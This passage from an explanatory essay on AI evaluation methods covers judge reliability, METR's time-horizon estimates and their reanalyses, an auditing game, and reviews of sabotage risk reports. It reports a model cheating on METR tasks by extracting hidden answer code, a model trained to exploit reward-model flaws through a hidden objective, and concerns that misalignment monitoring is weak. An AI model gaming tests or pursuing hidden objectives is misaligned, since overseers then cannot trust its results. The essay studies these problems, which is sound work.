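| Average rate, one attempt | 6% | 2% | B |
| Rate in the worst category, one attempt | 6% | 8% | A |
| Requests with any failure in ten attempts | 6% | 14% | A |

Model B's last figure, 14%, is the average of four categories. The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts at a weapons request is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and the other three categories are at zero.

The right summary depends on the risk. An evaluator who wants to know how often ordinary use goes wrong can use the average. If one category is much more dangerous than the others, the evaluator needs its rate separately. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, testing each request only once understates the risk.

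Counting a request as failed if any of ten attempts fails also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, a perfectly safe model will have an average failure rate of 1% per attempt, but 9.6% of requests will be counted as failed.

### What an evaluator should report

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways researchers can make a model look better than it is. These include choosing the prompt, the scoring metric or a subset of the benchmark after seeing the results. A developer could choose a judge prompt the same way, by trying 12 and publishing the lowest rate. Leech and colleagues suggest preregistration, and note that an evaluation is easier to plan in advance than model development.

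Taken together, the studies of AI judges support reporting at least the following:

- the exact judge model, the full judge prompt, the verdict rule and the treatment of verdicts that the software could not read
- the scores under a few alternative judges or prompts, chosen in advance, as well as the main one
- an unchanged rerun of each, with both the change in the total and the share of individual verdicts that changed
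- the rate in each category, and the reason for the chosen summary
- the uncertainty of each score, with a statement of what it covers

Yorke found that rerun disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the prompt, so both the rerun and the alternatives are necessary. For the last item, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether an interval accounts for the choice of test items, repeated runs of the judge, or errors in checking the judge against people. An interval that accounts only for the choice of requests would miss most of the variation in DeepSeek's rate.

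### Validate the judge instead?

A critic could say that if some judges are wrong, an evaluator should find a good one by comparing the judges' verdicts with people's, rather than report a range that mixes good judges with bad. Del Giudice and Gangestad made the same argument about multiverse analysis. According to a survey that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of studies of generated text that use an AI judge explicitly validate the judge against human judgement.

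Validation also allows the evaluator to correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction. Let q₁ be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, q₀ the share of harmless answers that it passes, and θ the true harmful-response rate. The judge will then report a rate of

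p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If both shares are 90% and the judge reports 18%, the true rate is 10%. Half of the apparent failures come from harmless answers.

The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 10%, but the judge passes only 86% of its harmless answers, perhaps because of their style. The judge will report 21.6%, and a correction based on the first model will give 14.5%, falsely suggesting that the second model is less safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore warns against using one set of human labels to correct several models without justification.

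Human labels vary too. For the child-safety benchmark *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked parents whether models' answers were acceptable. When a second parent relabelled a subset, the two agreed on only 78% of the answers. Labels are more consistent for some other tasks, but the choice of who labels, and by what definition, can also affect the results.

The objection is still a good reason to validate judges before varying them. Evaluators can use human labels to identify the judge prompts that are plainly too strict or too lenient, then report the range across the rest. People need not label every answer. In Zhang's data, the strictest and most lenient prompts must have produced different verdicts on at least about 97 of DeepSeek's 400 answers, and labelling those would be a manageable start. For the copyright requests, though, the benchmark's designers would first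 need to tell the labellers what counts as harm.

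## Several teams working on the same AI evaluation

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes a widely quoted measure of what AI models can do. It rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The results of individual runs are public, and METR's staff and several outsiders have reanalysed them. In other projects, several teams have tested the same model with their own methods.

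### From 228 tasks to one number

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

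METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which p is 1/2), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. For a four-hour task, t/h is 1/3, and (1/3)^0.6 is 0.52, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.52, or 66%. For a 24-hour task it is 40%. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours.

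The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't dominate. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times as much.

METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

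### One model, eight estimates

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR from March 2026, Alexander Barry tried 11 alternatives to METR's curve. Across the reasonable alternatives, the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the task suite could measure, so its estimates varied more than those of most other models.

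The shape of the curve matters because METR's version predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct it. To show the effect, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better.

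About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Most models' horizons change by 5–10% when the public tasks are left out, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of long machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 usually solved and its predecessor usually didn't. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

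The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are probably exaggerated, since extreme values in noisy data usually are. To correct for this, Barry added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise.

Together, these three forks give a small multiverse of eight estimates. The two marked "about" follow from percentage changes in Barry's note:

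| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's curve | One slope for all models |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11h 59m | about 8h 20m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 5h 45m |
| All tasks, corrected for noise | 7h 38m | 7h 51m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5h 20m | 5h 36m |

METR's published figure is the highest of the eight. Barry found that giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results better than any other method he tried, so METR's figure isn't the obvious choice. The noise correction is less certain, and he could not rule out any true reduction from 0% to 60%.

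Barry points out that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. All eight estimates do fall inside it, but that is easy when the interval's upper end is 12 times its lower end. The seven alternatives are all below the published figure, so an analyst who accepted any of them would think METR's estimate was too high, not just imprecise.

METR had also made a plain mistake, which Barry's note describes. Until March 2026, its code included a penalty that flattened the curves. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

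### The choice of tasks

Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The eight estimates support this view, since they differ by at most a factor of about 2.2 even though half of them leave out the public tasks. In the finance project, by contrast, the nonstandard error was on average about as large as the standard error.

In January 2026, METR changed the suite itself. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was wrong. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Progress looked faster because older models were rated lower and newer ones higher. The estimated doubling time of the leading horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

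METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the estimand (the quantity being estimated) has also changed a little, though nobody chose to change it. METR also notes that, of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, humans had completed only five under timed conditions. If the experts who estimated how long the other 26 take were consistently wrong in one direction, the recent trend would be wrong too.

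The software that runs the tests can also affect the results. METR switched to a different system at the same time, and on the old tasks the switch alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. On the new tasks, the two systems gave very similar results.

### What outsiders found in the same data

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

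Their two models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they used. The estimates changed most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model a general ability score, which it then converts into time. The rescaled ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the converted times did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability but a worse measure of time than their units suggest. A related 2025 post by shash42, *How to game the METR plot*, reports that plain accuracy on one of METR's three sets of tasks is enough to predict the trend in horizons.

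METR's staff would probably accept part of this. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original method, describes the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark performance into an intuitive comparison with people. He writes that he doesn't know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### Failed humans and typical tasks

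ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, questioned METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, although a failure after five hours suggests the task takes longer than five hours. Including these attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Barry's correction for noise, which was also an attempt to improve the human times, had an effect about as large but lowered the horizons.

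Kwa had already acknowledged that counting failures would lengthen the task times. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He also noted that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. None of these choices is clearly wrong, and he thinks consistency matters most.

A consistent error in METR's task times would distort the time horizons more than their growth rate. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler found this pattern, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation. METR may, however, have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

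Another dispute was about what a horizon means. The statistician Jonas Moss used a model that accounts for large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In this model, an "80% horizon" could refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to one picked at random, and the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the runs, easy and hard tasks together, so its figure is already closer to the random-task version.

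The 50% horizon has a similar ambiguity. It could mean that a model solves half the tasks of that length every time, or that it solves every task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether to delegate a particular task.

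### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, which gives it a half-life like a radioactive atom's. Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, which suggested that the risk falls as the task goes on, and Ord changed his mind. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion.

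Suppose half of the tasks of each length are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. An analyst who assumes that all tasks carry the same risk in a given hour would calculate a failure rate of 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The calculated rate falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer, even though the hourly risk within each task is constant.

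Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ. But the analyst must also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open models. Each time, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate on the same first steps. The task was artificial, and the result may not carry over to METR's suite, but it means that a better-fitting curve wouldn't be enough to show which explanation is right.

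These reanalyses used the same data, as in a many-analysts study, but the analysts asked different questions, knew about earlier results, and decided for themselves whether to publish. Someone who refitted METR's data and found nothing new would have had little reason to write a post about it. The published refits therefore show what can change the estimate, but their spread doesn't measure how much independent analysts would typically disagree.

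### When the suite runs out

By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

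Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it drops those attempts, and 60% if it counts them as successes. The tasks are then longer than the model's 50% horizon, equal to it, or shorter, depending on a choice unrelated to curve fitting. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers make the final decision.

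METR released a new version of its measurements on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover public models' ability to help automate AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe such capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) is a secondhand summary of the changes. The suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

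Open-ended tasks make METR's evaluations more like real research, but no program can grade them as pass or fail. The results can therefore also depend on the choice of grader, which hardly matters for tasks with a correct output.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In the next three exercises, the teams studied the same model instead of the same dataset. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a bad objective, then asked four teams to find it.

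Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that the second stage had not rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of scoring highly with reward models, whatever its users wanted.

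The four teams did not know any of this. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data identified the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included eliciting revealing behaviour from the model, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret.

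Access may have made the difference, but the result could also be chance. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, so anyone able to search it had an unusually strong lead. An auditor of an ordinary model might have the same access and find no such documents.

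The game's big advantage over many-analysts studies of real data is that its organisers knew the right answer. The red-card organisers could measure only whether their teams agreed. However, the game wasn't a many-analysts study, because each team made its own observations of the model and the teams did not all have the same evidence. With four teams and a single model, it also provides little evidence about how often competent auditors disagree.

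### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models. They released their reports together as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models followed the rules set for them well but did worse than o3 on jailbreaking tests, in which testers try to talk a model out of its safeguards.

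The tests for false statements show how much the choice of summary score can matter. Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and so made few mistakes. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less and made more. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first does better if the score is the number of false statements (5 against 30), but the second does better if it is the number of correct answers (25 against 60). The error rates among answered questions, 17% and 33%, don't account for how much refusals reduce a model's usefulness.

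The results also depended on model settings and graders. OpenAI ran Claude models with and without extended reasoning, which did not always improve their behaviour. It also reported that errors by its automatic graders had affected some of the jailbreaking results. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each knew its own models better and had developed its tests on them.

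Only two teams took part, and they used different tests. When Anthropic's simulated users and OpenAI's jailbreaks give different impressions of a model, the cause may be differences in the companies' judgement or in their tests. To tell which, both companies would have to grade the same answers.

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Government bodies have come closer to using a common procedure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed) has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, false statements and use of several languages. The exercise showed that small differences in how institutes set up the same test could change the results.

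The second, in 2025, tested two open models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five kinds of harm, and both AI judges and people graded the answers. The models' safeguards and the AI judges' reliability both varied by language. The participants recommended testing the judges' instructions more rigorously and giving human graders clearer guidelines. Both recommendations are consistent with the results of experiments with judge prompts in English alone.

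The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If a judge misses more harmful answers in Telugu than in English, a model will look safer in Telugu than it is. Human grading can correct this only if graders in different countries agree on what counts as harmful, and the call for clearer guidelines suggests that they sometimes did not.

The third exercise, also in 2025, moved on to AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants said they were mainly interested in the problems of running such tests, not in the models' scores. An agent's result can depend on its step limit, number of attempts and available tools, as well as on the grader.

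These exercises were designed to make the institutes' methods more alike, whereas a many-analysts study lets each team choose its own. The institutes also divided up much of the work, for instance by language, so most answers were not independently assessed by every institute. The differences between the institutes are useful warnings, but they don't provide an estimate of how far two institutes would disagree about the same model.

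### One risk report, two sets of reasons

Companies also publish arguments that their models are safe, and outsiders can check whether they would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe at very low but not fully negligible. Two Anthropic employees wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

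By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

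Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict for different reasons, and a tally of verdicts would not show this difference. It matters because a conclusion that rests on limited capability no longer holds once models become more capable, while one that rests on good safeguards could still hold. Some teams in the Lisbon hackathon also gave the same answer for incompatible reasons.

METR's judgement also depended on what it was allowed to see. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could have reached a different view using the same methods.

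A review of this kind is closer to peer review than to a many-analysts study. The reviewers start from the company's argument rather than the raw evidence, and the company can revise that argument in response. METR published two versions of its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for the February 2026 report and one for a revision it received in March. With only one outside reviewer, it is also impossible to tell how much outside reviewers would differ.

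### No full study on alignment data so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full many-analysts study of alignment data, such as records of a model's behaviour. The reanalyses of METR's runs use the most similar data but concern capability, and the auditing game had the most similar question but involved only four teams.

Such a study could use existing methods. An organiser could give 50 teams the same 2,000 records of an AI agent at work and ask them to estimate how often the agent knowingly broke its instructions. Each team would also report its uncertainty and list the records it counted as violations. The organiser could plant some violations, as Marks and colleagues planted an objective, to test the teams' accuracy as well as their agreement.

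Getting the records would be harder. The most important ones come from companies' internal use of their strongest models, and they may contain confidential code or reveal how to evade monitoring. METR's October review showed that withheld examples can change a reader's mind, so teams given only public records might agree closely on a wrong answer.
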